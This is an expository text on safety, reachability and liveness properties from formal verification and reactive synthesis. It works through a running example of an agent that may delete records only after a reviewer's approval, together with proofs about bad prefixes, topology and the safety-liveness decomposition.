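# Safety and reachability properties as specifications for AI agents and their environments

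## Agents, environments and infinite behaviours

Safety properties and reachability properties are two kinds of requirement for systems that keep running. A safety property holds of an endless run when every finite beginning of the run is acceptable. A reachability property holds when some finite beginning achieves a goal. "Never delete a record without approval" is a safety property, and "delete a record at some point" is a reachability property. Designers use them to specify what an agent must avoid, what it must accomplish, and what it may assume about its environment.

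"Agent" has a broad meaning here. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (De Giacomo, Hagemeier and colleagues, 2026) groups processes, protocols, controllers and robots together because they all interact with an environment while they run. The paper studies reactive synthesis, in which an algorithm constructs the agent's decision rule from a specification. This only works if the specification is exact, and most of the definitions below are there to make it exact.

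### Origins in program verification

In 1967, Robert Floyd showed how to prove that an ordinary program gives a right answer if it stops, and that it does stop. Leslie Lamport needed something more general because he was writing algorithms for several processes running at once, and few of those had any reason to stop. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, introduced the distinction between safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. His first worked example of safety was a buffer that one process fills and another empties. The first process must never add a message to a full buffer, and the second must never take one from an empty buffer.

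Lamport's two definitions don't use the words "bad" or "good". Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, set out to give exact definitions based on the informal slogan people now repeat, that bad things never happen and good things eventually do. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, says he took the names "safety" and "liveness" from Petri nets, an older model of concurrent processes, where they had other meanings.

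Also in 1977, Amir Pnueli brought temporal logic into computer science with *The Temporal Logic of Programs*. Pnueli (1977) complained that the classical approach to correctness covered only programs with a beginning and an end. It left out operating systems, which are meant to keep responding to outside requests and for which halting is abnormal. He adapted a logic of tenses that Rescher and Urquhart had studied, and used it to express two main notions: invariance, where something holds throughout a run, and eventuality, where one situation is always eventually followed by another. Lamport and Susan Owicki soon saw that this logic was better for writing liveness proofs than Lamport's own method, which he had found "complicated and ugly".

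### Rounds, behaviours and properties

Both men were reasoning about existing programs. When an agent's behaviour is still undecided, the set-up is a game in which the agent and its environment take turns forever. In each round, the agent moves first and the environment responds. Each player controls its own set of yes-or-no facts and moves by choosing which of them are true in that round. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2025) use this turn order in *LTLf Synthesis Under Environment Specifications for Reachability and Safety Properties*, and point out that in reactive synthesis the environment usually moves first.

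An agent might manage a set of records, with a human reviewer as its environment. In each round, the agent may request approval (r), delete a record (d), do both or do neither. The reviewer then either approves (a) or does not. The agent has four possible moves and the reviewer has two, so a round has eight possible outcomes. The set of actions taken identifies each outcome. For example, {r, a} is a round with only a request and an approval, and ∅ is a round with no actions.

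The agent's rule is that each deletion needs an approval that the reviewer gave in an earlier round and that no previous deletion has used up. Approvals do not accumulate, so two in a row still permit only one deletion. The agent's goal is that some deletion happens.

A **behaviour** is an infinite sequence of rounds, each recording what the agent and the environment did. (The literature also says "trace" or "play".) Here are three:

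| Behaviour | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Every later round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful and successful | {r, a} | {d} | ∅ | ∅ |
| Lawful but idle | {r, a} | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ |
| Unlawful | {r, a} | {d} | {d} | ∅ |

In the unlawful behaviour, the first deletion uses up the approval and the second has none. The behaviour still reaches the goal, so the goal alone would be a poor specification of what anyone wants from this agent. In the idle behaviour, the agent obtains approval but never uses it. This breaks no rule about deletions, but the agent never reaches the goal.

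A **prefix** is a non-empty finite beginning of a behaviour, such as its first round or its first five hundred rounds. All three behaviours in the table share their one-round prefix, and the successful and unlawful ones also share their two-round prefix.

A **property** is the set of behaviours that meet some requirement. The goal, as a property, is the set of all behaviours that contain at least one deletion. A behaviour is either in the set or not, so a single unlawful deletion breaks the rule just as a thousand would. A property also applies to one behaviour at a time, so it cannot express a requirement on how often something happens across many runs. Rounds give the order of events but not the time between them. Pnueli noted that whether a system responds within ten milliseconds or ten seconds is a separate question, and he left it out of his logic.

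### Why behaviours never end

Behaviours continue forever, even after the agent has made the deletion that completes its task, because the prohibition still applies. The successful and the unlawful behaviour make the same moves up to the goal in round 2 and differ only in round 3. If behaviours ended at the goal, the two would be identical, and the prohibition would not cover the unlawful deletion.

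The environment also keeps running. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024), in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*, point to planning domains, the models of actions and their effects that AI planners use. A domain keeps responding to actions for ever, so a description of it is a requirement on infinite behaviours even if every goal set in it is finite. The reviewer in the example can likewise go on granting or withholding approval long after the agent has reached its goal.

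An agent can still stop by making the empty move in every round from some point onwards, as all three agents in the table do. Alpern and Schneider similarly treat a program that terminates as repeating its final state for ever. No real database agent will run for an infinite time. We model its behaviour as infinite because we don't know which round will be the last, and a fixed last round would be one more fact that every rule would have to include. Lamport also defends infinite sets of program states on the ground of simplicity, arguing that we teach children arithmetic with infinitely many integers because a finite set would be harder to explain.

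Planning researchers have often preferred finite runs, and with reason. A planner receives a goal, finds a plan, executes it and waits for the next goal, which suits goals that a finite run can satisfy. Logics for finite runs also led to synthesis tools that scale far better than earlier ones. The approach here keeps much of that benefit because its formulas apply only to finite prefixes of the infinite behaviours.

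### Strategies and what they enforce

A **strategy** is a rule that gives a player's next move for every history so far. Write M_ag for the set of the agent's possible moves and M_env for the set of the environment's. Then the two kinds of strategy are functions:

- agent: σ_ag : (M_env)* → M_ag
- environment: σ_env : (M_ag)⁺ → M_env

The star means any finite sequence, including the empty one, and the plus means any non-empty finite sequence. The agent moves first in each round, so its strategy must give a move for the empty sequence. The environment always has at least one agent move to respond to, and its response can depend on the agent's current move as well as the earlier ones. Neither function needs the player's own past moves as input, because the strategy itself determines them.

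One strategy for the deletion agent, *ask first*, is to request approval in every round until the reviewer approves, delete once in the following round, and do nothing after that. Paired with a reviewer who approves exactly when there is a request, this strategy produces the lawful and successful behaviour in the table, while with a reviewer who never approves, it produces {r}, {r}, {r} and so on forever. Any two strategies, one for each player, produce exactly one behaviour.

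A strategy **enforces** a property if every behaviour it can produce has that property, whatever the other player does. *Ask first* enforces the rule, since it deletes at most once and only in the round right after an approval. It does not enforce the goal, because the reviewer may never approve. A strategy that deletes a record in round 1 enforces the goal but breaks the rule. No strategy enforces both, because if the reviewer never approves, every deletion breaks the rule. Whether the agent can guarantee both therefore depends on what it may assume about the reviewer.

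The environment can also enforce properties. The reviewer who never approves enforces the property that either no deletion happens or the agent breaks the rule.

Enforcing a property means guaranteeing it against every possible opponent, however unlikely. A reviewer who would withhold approval for ever once in a million runs therefore defeats *ask first* just as surely as one who always does. Aminof and colleagues assume in their 2025 paper that both players see everything that has happened and that neither randomises. Ruling out randomisation does not exclude any reviewer behaviour, because any behaviour a randomising reviewer might produce could also come from a reviewer with a fixed strategy, and enforcing already covers all such reviewers.

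### Judging a prefix at its last round

To state the rule exactly, one needs a formula that is true or false of a finite prefix. The convenient kind looks backwards from the prefix's last round. It uses the ordinary connectives ¬ ("not") and → ("if … then") together with two operators for the past, which Aminof and colleagues define in their 2024 paper. With rounds numbered from 1:

- Yφ ("in the previous round, φ") is true at round n if n is greater than 1 and φ is true at round n − 1.
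- φ S ψ ("φ since ψ") is true at round n if ψ is true at some round k ≤ n and φ is true at every round after k, up to and including n.

The rule then becomes

d → Y(¬d S a)

on every prefix. The inner part, ¬d S a, is true when the reviewer has given an approval and no deletion has come in any later round; in other words, when an unused approval stands. The Y moves that test back one round, so the whole formula reads: if the agent deletes now, an unused approval stood at the end of the previous round. Y is false in round 1 whatever follows it, so a deletion in round 1 always breaks the rule. An approval in the same round as a deletion comes too late for that deletion, because the agent moves first, but it does count for the next one.

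Worked through for the unlawful behaviour, the formula comes out like this:

| | Round 1: {r, a} | Round 2: {d} | Round 3: {d} | Round 4: ∅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬d S a | true | false | false | false |
| Y(¬d S a) | false | true | false | false |
| d → Y(¬d S a) | true | true | **false** | true |

The last column shows the formula as true of the four-round prefix, although the agent broke the rule in round 3. The formula checks only deletions in the last round of a prefix, and the agent deletes nothing in round 4. The breach still counts because the formula must hold on *every* prefix, including the three-round one.

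Checking the formula round by round requires storing only one yes-or-no value, which records whether there is an unused approval. The value is "yes" if the reviewer has just approved, or if it was "yes" a round ago and the agent has not deleted since. Because there is only one value, approvals do not accumulate. In {a}, {a}, {d}, {d}, the first deletion resets the value to "no", so the second fails the test. In effect, the rule treats approvals like messages in Lamport's buffer, with room for only one.

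This notation cannot express a more permissive rule that allows one deletion for each approval, however many approvals have accumulated. Every formula in the notation corresponds to a machine with finitely many states, and an unlimited count needs infinitely many. A rule that caps unused approvals at, say, three could be expressed, but the formula would be longer.

The goal is simpler. It is the formula d, on some prefix: there must be a prefix whose last round contains a deletion.

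*Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) covers linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf), which also expresses requirements on a prefix but is read forwards from the first round. LTLf can express exactly the same requirements, though translating in either direction may make a formula exponentially longer.

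## Safety and reachability properties

The rule and the goal in the deletion example each combine a formula that is true or false of a prefix with a condition on how many prefixes must satisfy it. The rule requires all prefixes to satisfy its formula, and the goal requires at least one. The general definitions keep this pattern but allow any set of prefixes in place of the formula.

### The two definitions

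A property P is a **safety property** if and only if there is a set T of prefixes such that, for every behaviour w,

w ∈ P if and only if every prefix of w is in T.

T is then a set of *acceptable* prefixes. A property P is a **reachability property** if and only if there is a set T of prefixes such that, for every behaviour w,

w ∈ P if and only if some prefix of w is in T.

Here T is a set of *goal* prefixes. Many authors call reachability properties "guarantee" or "co-safety" properties.

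If a formula φ picks out the prefixes in T, we write the safety property as ∀φ and the reachability property as ∃φ. The deletion rule is ∀(d → Y(¬d S a)), and the goal is ∃d. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (Weinhuber, Prokop et al., 2026) calls ∀ and ∃ prefix quantifiers. They range over the prefixes of a single behaviour, not over all behaviours.

Both directions of the inner "if and only if" matter. In 2023 Aminof and colleagues printed only one: P is a safety property if some set T contains every prefix of every behaviour in P. Their definition of reachability has the same gap, and the journal version of 2025 keeps the wording. Read literally, it admits everything:

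- Take any property P, and let T be the set of all prefixes.
- Every behaviour in P has all its prefixes in T, and therefore also at least one, so P passes both tests.

The slip does not affect Aminof and colleagues' results, because their algorithms work on ∀φ and ∃φ, which they define correctly a few lines later. The opposite direction alone does not define safety either. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) requires only that a behaviour has the property *if* all its prefixes are in the set. Every property meets this condition when the set is empty.

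### Bad prefixes and good prefixes

A **bad prefix** for P is a prefix such that no behaviour beginning with it is in P. A **good prefix** for P is a prefix such that every behaviour beginning with it is in P. Every continuation of a bad prefix is also bad, and the same is true of good prefixes.

Bad prefixes give a second definition of safety, which is often the easier one to apply:

*P is a safety property if and only if every behaviour outside P has a bad prefix.*

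To prove this, suppose first that P is a safety property with acceptable set T, and that w is outside P. Then some prefix u of w is not in T. Every behaviour that begins with u has the same unacceptable prefix, so none of them is in P, and u is bad.

Now suppose that every behaviour outside P has a bad prefix, and let T be the set of all prefixes that are not bad. If a behaviour is in P, then each of its prefixes has a continuation in P, namely the behaviour itself, so none of them is bad and all are in T. A behaviour outside P has a bad prefix, which is not in T. So a behaviour is in P exactly when all its prefixes are in T, as the definition requires.

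Alpern and Schneider start from this second version. They hold that a violation of a safety property must happen at an identifiable point and that nothing later can remedy it.

An acceptable prefix can still be bad. The four-round prefix {r, a}, {d}, {d}, ∅ satisfies the formula for the deletion rule, so it is acceptable, but it is bad because nothing can undo the unlawful deletion in round 3. A safety property P can have many acceptable sets, and the smallest is the set of prefixes that are not bad. This is because every prefix that is not bad begins some behaviour in P, and all prefixes of a behaviour in P must be acceptable.

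This smallest set has a simple shape. If each prefix is a node and its one-round continuations are the branches above it, removing the bad prefixes leaves a tree with no dead ends. The behaviours in P are exactly the infinite paths of this tree. *Infinite trees* (2025) proves that this correspondence between safety properties and trees with no dead ends is one-to-one.

For reachability, the mirror statement is:

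*P is a reachability property if and only if every behaviour in P has a good prefix.*

The proof is the same with the roles exchanged, and the good prefixes form the largest possible set of goal prefixes. In the deletion example, {r, a}, {d}, ∅ is a good prefix for the goal because the deletion has already happened, even though the formula d is false in the last round.

"Good" and "bad" describe only what a prefix settles about a property. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) uses "definitive" for both, "just without any moral judgement". The neutral word has some advantages, because a good prefix for the property "some deletion lacks an approval" is a record of the agent breaking its rule.

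### Complements

That last property is the complement of the deletion rule: it contains exactly the behaviours that the rule excludes. It is also a reachability property, and this is no accident. A behaviour is outside ∀φ when not every prefix satisfies φ, which is to say when some prefix satisfies ¬φ. Hence

∀φ = ¬∃¬φ and ∃φ = ¬∀¬φ.

The argument also works without a formula. If T is the acceptable set of a safety property, the prefixes outside T are the goal prefixes of its complement. So the complement of every safety property is a reachability property, and vice versa.

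For the deletion rule, φ is d → Y(¬d S a). Its negation is d ∧ ¬Y(¬d S a), which is true when the last round contains a deletion and no unused approval stood before it. The complement of the rule is therefore

∃(d ∧ ¬Y(¬d S a)),

or "some deletion lacks an approval". The unlawful behaviour {r, a}, {d}, {d}, ∅, ∅, … is in it because of its three-round prefix. That prefix is bad for the rule and good for the complement, and in general the bad prefixes of any property are the good prefixes of its complement. The goal ∃d has the complement ∀¬d, "never delete".

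People also say more loosely that safety and reachability complement each other, meaning that a designer usually needs one of each. The rule keeps the agent from deleting without approval, and the goal keeps it from sitting idle forever. But the rule and the goal are not complements as sets. If they were, no behaviour could satisfy both, whereas an agent that gets approval and then deletes does satisfy both. The set complement of the goal is "never delete", which is much stricter than the agent's rule.

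### Combining properties

Two of the four ways to combine these properties work exactly as one would hope:

- ∀φ ∧ ∀ψ = ∀(φ ∧ ψ)
- ∃φ ∨ ∃ψ = ∃(φ ∨ ψ)

Every prefix satisfies both φ and ψ if and only if every prefix satisfies φ and every prefix satisfies ψ. The second equation follows from the first by taking complements.

The other two combinations need more care. For example, we can't move "or" inside ∀. Suppose the formula a is true of a prefix if the reviewer approves in its last round. Then ∀a ∨ ∀¬a contains only the behaviours in which the reviewer approves in every round or never approves, while ∀(a ∨ ¬a) contains every behaviour, because each round either has an approval or doesn't.

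The union ∀a ∨ ∀¬a is still a safety property. Any behaviour outside it has a round with an approval and a round without one, and any prefix that includes both is a bad prefix. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2001) illustrates its formal definition of safety with an abstract version of this example, the property that contains only the two sequences 000… and 111….

To write such a union as a single formula, we need to remember what happened in earlier rounds. Aminof and colleagues define two operators that do this. Hφ is true at a round if φ has been true at every round so far, and Oφ is true if φ has been true at least once so far. With them, for formulas that look backwards:

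- ∀φ ∨ ∀ψ = ∀(Hφ ∨ Hψ)
- ∃φ ∧ ∃ψ = ∃(Oφ ∧ Oψ)

Suppose a behaviour is outside ∀φ ∨ ∀ψ. Then φ fails at some round m and ψ fails at some round n. In the later of those rounds, Hφ and Hψ are both false, so the behaviour is also outside the right-hand side. If a behaviour is inside the left-hand side, then one of Hφ and Hψ is true in every round, so it is inside the right-hand side. The second equation again follows by complement. The difference between ∃r ∧ ∃d and ∃(r ∧ d) matters in practice, because the first requires a request at some time and a deletion at some time, while the second requires both in the same round.

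Alpern and Schneider's statement that unions of safety properties are safety properties holds in general only for finite unions, while intersections of safety properties are safety properties even when infinite. The proof for unions picks the later of two rounds, and an infinite collection may have no latest round. For each number n, "fewer than n deletions" is a safety property, because a prefix with n deletions is bad. The union of these properties is "only finitely many deletions", which excludes some behaviours but has no bad prefix, since deletions can stop after any prefix. It is therefore not a safety property. Amjad and colleagues use the corresponding family of reachability properties, which require an event to happen at least once, at least twice and so on. Their intersection requires the event to happen infinitely often, which no prefix can guarantee.

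In a long list of rules, a prefix can be bad for the rules together without being bad for any one of them. Suppose one rule requires a deletion in the round after each approval, and another forbids a deletion in that round. After the one-round prefix {a}, the agent can still satisfy either rule but not both, so {a} is bad only for the combination. An agent may thus have complied with every rule so far and already be certain to break one. The formula for the combined rule is still true of {a}, so an acceptable prefix can be bad because of a future violation as well as a past one. Amjad and colleagues describe the same effect for good prefixes, which can be good for a union without being good for either part of it.

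### Open and closed sets

Topology, the mathematics of nearness and limits, gives another description of the two classes. Let the distance between two different behaviours be 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of rounds before they first differ, and let the distance from a behaviour to itself be 0. In the deletion example, the lawful and successful behaviour agrees with the idle one for one round and with the unlawful one for two, so its distances from them are 1/2 and 1/4. The behaviours within distance 2⁻ⁿ of a behaviour w are exactly those that share its first n rounds.

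A set is *open* if, for each member, everything within some positive distance of it is also in the set. For a set of behaviours, this means that each member has a good prefix, which is a prefix whose continuations are all in the set. So the open sets are the reachability properties. A set is *closed* if its complement is open, so the closed sets are the safety properties.

Equivalently, a set is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. For example, if the reviewer never approves and the first agent deletes only in round 1, the second only in round 2, and so on, their behaviours converge to the one in which nothing ever happens. Each of these behaviours reaches the goal but the limit does not, so the goal is not closed and therefore not a safety property. The deletion rule, by contrast, is closed. If a sequence of lawful behaviours has a limit, every prefix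 of the limit is also a prefix of some lawful behaviour, so the limit never breaks the rule.

Alpern and Schneider credit this description to Gordon Plotkin. Amjad and colleagues later proved the equivalence again from their theory of definitive prefixes and checked every step with Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs. The topology also explains the closure rules, as *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (2025) shows. In any topological space, every intersection of closed sets is closed, but a union of closed sets is guaranteed to be closed only if it is finite. For open sets, the roles of union and intersection are reversed.

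### Deadlines and fixed rounds

A property can be both a reachability property and a safety property. For example, "delete by round 10" is a reachability property because every behaviour that satisfies it has a goal prefix, which contains a deletion in one of the first ten rounds. It is also a safety property because every behaviour that violates it has a bad prefix, namely ten rounds without a deletion.

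The deadline requires a deletion to happen at some time, yet it satisfies Alpern and Schneider's definition of safety. This is hard to reconcile with their remark that a safety property can never require something to happen "sometime, as opposed to always". The remark is correct for requirements with no time limit, and the argument below makes this precise.

Say that round k **settles** a property if the first k rounds of any behaviour are enough to determine whether the behaviour has the property. Round 10 settles the deadline. Whenever some round k settles a property, every prefix of k rounds is either good or bad, so the property belongs to both classes. The converse is also true when each round has only finitely many possible outcomes:

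*A property is both a safety and a reachability property if and only if some fixed round settles it.*

Suppose P is both a safety property and a reachability property. Then every behaviour in P has a good prefix, and every behaviour outside P has a bad prefix. A prefix is *undecided* if it is neither good nor bad. If a prefix is undecided, so are all its shorter prefixes, because extending a good or bad prefix never changes its status.

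Suppose that no fixed round settles P. Then there are undecided prefixes of every length, and so infinitely many of them. A round in the deletion example has eight possible outcomes, so infinitely many of these prefixes must share the same first round. Infinitely many of those must also share the same second round, and so on. Choosing such a round at each step gives a behaviour whose prefixes are all undecided, because each one begins a longer undecided prefix. This contradicts the fact that every behaviour has a good or bad prefix, so some fixed round must settle P.

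The same argument strengthens Alpern and Schneider's remark. Suppose every behaviour in a safety property contains a deletion. If there were prefixes of every length that were not bad and contained no deletion, we could choose rounds as before and build a behaviour with no deletion and no bad prefix. That behaviour would have the property, which is a contradiction. So from some length onwards, every prefix without a deletion is bad. A safety property can therefore require a deletion only by setting a deadline for it, even if the deadline isn't written down.

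*Variations on Safety* (Kupferman, 2014) surveys these results, which go back to *On Bounded Specifications*, Kupferman's earlier paper with Moshe Vardi, where properties of this kind are called bounded. The survey also gives an upper limit on the round k when finite automata describe the property. A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a behaviour one round at a time, and a nondeterministic one may have several possible next states. If the smallest nondeterministic automaton for P has m states and the smallest for its complement has n, then whether a behaviour satisfies P is settled by round m × n at the latest.

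The proof uses the fact that P and its complement are both safety properties, so each has an automaton that accepts exactly the behaviours it can read without getting stuck. Suppose some prefix of m × n rounds were undecided. Then both automata could read it without getting stuck, because it could be extended to a behaviour in P or to one outside it. There are only m × n pairs of states, so the automata must be in the same pair of states at two points in the prefix. Repeating the stretch between those points for ever produces a behaviour that both automata accept, which is impossible because no behaviour can be both in P and outside it.

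The restriction to finitely many outcomes is necessary. For example, an agent might be able to announce any whole number n in round 1 and then be required to delete within the next n rounds. Every behaviour has a good or bad prefix, so the property belongs to both classes, but no fixed round is late enough to decide it for every behaviour, because the agent can always announce a larger number. In topological terms, the difference is that the space of behaviours is *compact* in the finite case. *Probability Trees* (2025) proves that the infinite paths of a tree form a compact space exactly when each node has finitely many branches.

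### Rules that depend on history

Many safety properties can be written as a list of forbidden states, such as places where a robot must not go, but the definition is much broader. In the deletion example, whether the round {d} is lawful depends on what came before it. In the unlawful behaviour, {d} is lawful in round 2 but unlawful in round 3.

Looking back a fixed number of rounds is not enough either. Kupferman calls a property *k-checkable* if there is a list of allowed stretches of k rounds, and a behaviour has the property exactly when every stretch of k rounds in it is on the list. "The reviewer never approves twice in a row" is 2-checkable. The deletion rule is not k-checkable for any k. To see why, compare two behaviours:

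- Lawful: the reviewer approves in round 1, nothing happens for k rounds, and then the agent deletes once.
- Unlawful: nothing happens for k rounds, and then the agent deletes once.

Both are idle afterwards. Every stretch of k rounds in the unlawful behaviour also occurs in the lawful one, because the approval is too far back to appear in the same stretch as the deletion. Any list that allows the lawful behaviour must therefore also allow the unlawful one.

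One can still turn the rule into a list of forbidden states by adding memory to the state. Here, the yes-or-no value that records an unused approval is enough. The rule then forbids exactly the rounds in which the agent deletes while that value is "no". Synthesis algorithms rely on adding memory in this way, and it always works for a rule of the form ∀φ because a finite-state machine can check φ.

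In *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights*, Zhu and De Giacomo (2022) use history-dependent safety properties to describe an environment whose response may depend on more than its current state. They also recall a theorem that every safety property expressible in linear temporal logic can be written as ∀φ, with φ in LTLf. Some safety properties cannot be written this way, such as the more permissive rule that allows one deletion for each accumulated approval. That rule is a safety property because the first deletion without an approval left to cover it completes a bad prefix.

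### Finding the bad prefixes of a formula

A designer can see that a rule of the form ∀φ is a safety property, but specifications are often written in ordinary linear temporal logic (LTL), which is evaluated forwards over an infinite behaviour. Its operators include Gφ ("φ from now on, always"), Fφ ("φ now or at some later time") and Xφ ("φ in the next round"). Some LTL formulas are easy to classify. If negation applies only to single facts, a formula that uses G and X but not F expresses a safety property, and one that uses F and X but not G expresses a reachability property. Weinhuber and colleagues explain that F requires a witness within finite time, while G holds unless something violates it within finite time.

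A formula that mixes the two may still express a safety property, but deciding whether it does is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the length of the input. A. Prasad Sistla proved this for LTL formulas, and Kupferman and Vardi extended the result to a more general type of automaton.

Kupferman and Vardi wanted to reduce the computation that model checking requires. A model checker takes a model of a system and a formula, and determines whether every behaviour of the model satisfies the formula. In general it has to search for a violation that consists of a path followed by a cycle the system can repeat forever, which is often infeasible on large systems. For a safety property it can search for a bad prefix instead, which is simpler and gives the user a finite example of what went wrong.

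The obvious plan is to build an automaton that accepts all the bad prefixes of the formula, which Kupferman and Vardi call a *tight* automaton. They proved that, for an LTL formula of length n, this automaton may need a number of states doubly exponential in √n, and that a number doubly exponential in n always suffices.

A smaller example from their proof shows why the automata can get so large. Take sequences of the symbols 1 to n and a marker. The property requires that a marker appears and that the symbol right after the first marker is either another marker or a number that appeared before it. This is a reachability property, and a small nondeterministic automaton recognises it by guessing in advance which number will follow the marker. If all n numbers have appeared and then the first marker comes, the sequence so far is already a good prefix, because any next symbol will satisfy the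 property. To recognise such prefixes, an automaton has to keep track of which numbers have appeared, and there are 2ⁿ possible sets. By duality, these good prefixes are the bad prefixes of the complement, which is a safety property. For LTL formulas, Kupferman and Vardi replace the single numbers with strings of n bits. There are 2ⁿ such strings, and so 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible sets of them.

A model checker doesn't need every bad prefix, however. It is enough to have at least one for each violation, and Kupferman and Vardi call an automaton that accepts such a selection *fine*. To find one cheaply, they single out the *informative* bad prefixes, in which each part of the formula's failure is visible within the prefix. Consider the formula

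G(¬d ∨ (Xa ∧ X¬a)),

which allows a deletion only if the reviewer both approves and doesn't approve in the next round. That can't happen, so the formula amounts to "never delete". A single round with a deletion is already a bad prefix, but one has to notice the contradiction to know it. One round later the prefix is informative, because whichever way the reviewer acted, one of the two demands has visibly failed.

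Kupferman and Vardi divide safety formulas into three levels on this basis:

- *Intentionally safe*: every bad prefix is informative. The plain formula G¬d is an example.
- *Accidentally safe*: some bad prefixes are not informative, but every violation has one that is. The formula with the contradictory demand is an example.
- *Pathologically safe*: some violation has no informative bad prefix at all.

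Their example of the last kind uses three facts, p, q and r:

[G(q ∨ FGp) ∧ G(r ∨ FG¬p)] ∨ Gq ∨ Gr.

If q and r each fail at some round, the formula can hold only if p is eventually always true and also eventually always false, which is impossible. So the whole formula means "q always, or r always", and any prefix in which both q and r have failed is bad. But if p keeps switching between true and false, no finite prefix refutes either claim about p, so the reason for the failure never becomes visible.

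Intentionally and accidentally safe formulas don't require this extra work. An automaton for their informative prefixes is no harder to build than the one a model checker would use anyway, and its size is at most exponential in the formula. The automaton is tight for intentionally safe formulas and fine for accidentally safe ones. Kupferman and Vardi therefore advise searching for an informative bad prefix first. If there is none, the tool should test whether the formula is pathologically safe, which is also PSPACE-complete. A pathologically safe formula is needlessly complicated and worth simplifying.

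Backward-looking rules such as the deletion rule avoid most of this trouble. A machine that evaluates φ after each round and stops at the first failure accepts one bad prefix for every violation of ∀φ, so it is fine. Aminof and colleagues noted in 2024 that such a machine needs at most exponentially many states in the length of φ. The machine is not always tight, as the two contradictory rules about approvals showed, but we can make it tight just by finding the states from which every continuation leads to a failure.

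### Violations that depend on the other player

A prefix is bad only if *no* continuation satisfies the property, regardless of which player would have to bring it about. This can be too generous to an agent. For example, "every request is eventually approved" has no bad prefixes, because the reviewer could always approve later. It is therefore not a safety property but a liveness property, meaning that every finite sequence of rounds can be extended to satisfy it. But the agent cannot make the reviewer approve a pending request.

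Kupferman calls a prefix *system bad* if the system, here the agent, has no strategy after it that enforces the property. A property is *reactively safe* if every behaviour that violates it has a system bad prefix. Rüdiger Ehlers and Bernd Finkbeiner introduced this notion in 2011. Every safety property is reactively safe, and so is the property about requests. Unlike a bad prefix, a system bad prefix can still be extended to a behaviour that satisfies the property. After {r}, the agent can't enforce the property because approval depends on the reviewer. After {r}, {a}, the reviewer has given approval, and the agent can enforce the property by making no more requests.

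Kupferman and Sigal Weiner proved that for every reactively safe property there is an ordinary safety property that exactly the same systems enforce. For the property that every request is approved, one such safety property is "never request". An agent that makes a request may face a reviewer who never approves, so only agents that never make requests can guarantee the original property.

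## Properties that are neither safety nor reachability

The deletion agent has to obey its rule for ever and also delete at least once. As a formula, the full task is

∀(d → Y(¬d S a)) ∧ ∃d.

The task is not a safety property, because the lawful but idle behaviour {r, a}, ∅, ∅, … fails it without having a bad prefix. However long the agent waits, the approval remains unused and the agent can still use it to delete lawfully. The task is not a reachability property either, because the behaviour {r, a}, {d}, ∅, ∅, … meets it without having a good prefix. After any number of rounds, the agent can still delete without approval.

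### Liveness

A **liveness property**, such as "every request is eventually approved", has no bad prefixes, meaning that every finite sequence of rounds can be continued into a behaviour that satisfies it. Alpern and Schneider, who proposed this definition, argue that no definition of liveness could be more permissive. If some finite sequence had no continuation in a property P, then P would prohibit that sequence and so would be partly a safety property.

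Alpern and Schneider also considered stricter definitions of liveness. One requires a single continuation that satisfies the property when appended to any finite sequence. This would exclude the following property: if the agent makes a request in round 1, then from some round on the reviewer always approves, and otherwise from some round on the reviewer never approves. Every finite sequence has a suitable continuation, but which one is suitable depends on round 1. They thought such a property should count as liveness, since it requires something to happen eventually.

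The slogan "something good eventually happens" fits reachability as well as it fits liveness, and people often confuse the two. Three cases separate them:

| Property | Reachability? | Liveness? |
|---|---|---|
| Eventually delete | yes | yes |
| No deletion until an approval, which comes | yes | no |
| Approval infinitely often | no | yes |

The first is the goal ∃d. A deletion completes a good prefix, and every finite sequence can continue with a deletion. The second is ∃(a ∧ H¬d), since it requires a prefix that ends with an approval and contains no deletion. It is not a liveness property because {d} is a bad prefix. If the agent deletes before any approval, no later approval can satisfy the property. The third has no bad prefixes because the reviewer can always start approving, and no good prefixes because the reviewer can always stop.

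Peled and Havelund give these classes more descriptive names, which *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) restates for LTL. Reachability properties are "always finitely satisfiable", meaning every success has a finite prefix that confirms it. Liveness properties are "never finitely refutable", meaning no finite prefix confirms a failure. A property can meet either condition without the other.

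By contrast, the only property that is both a safety property and a liveness property is the one that contains every behaviour. Every behaviour outside a safety property has a bad prefix, and a liveness property has no bad prefixes, so a property that is both cannot exclude any behaviour.

### Splitting a property into safety and liveness

The deletion task is not a liveness property either, since {d} is a bad prefix for it. But it is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and Alpern and Schneider proved that this is always possible:

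*Every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.*

Their proof uses topology, where the liveness properties are the *dense* sets, which have members arbitrarily close to every behaviour. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, give a version that needs only bad prefixes. For any property P, define two others:

- S contains the behaviours that have no bad prefix for P.
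- L contains the behaviours that are in P or have a bad prefix for P.

S is a safety property whose acceptable prefixes are those that are not bad for P. L is a liveness property because every prefix u can be extended to a behaviour in L. If u is bad for P, then every behaviour that begins with u is in L. If u is not bad for P, then some behaviour that begins with u is in P, and therefore in L.

It remains to show that P is the intersection of S and L. A behaviour in P has no bad prefix, so it is in both. Conversely, every behaviour in L is in P or has a bad prefix. If it is also in S, it has no bad prefix, so it is in P.

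For the deletion task, a prefix is bad exactly when it contains an unlawful deletion, because after any other prefix the reviewer can approve and the agent can then delete and stop. S is therefore the deletion rule. L contains the behaviours that complete the task and those that break the rule. These are exactly the behaviours with at least one deletion, since breaking the rule also involves a deletion. The construction returns the rule and the goal as the designer wrote them.

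It doesn't always do so. Suppose the designer adds a rule against any deletion after round 10. Nine rounds without an approval are now a bad prefix because the agent can no longer make a permitted deletion in time, even though it has broken no rule. The new rule gives the goal a deadline, so the whole task becomes a safety property, and L contains every behaviour.

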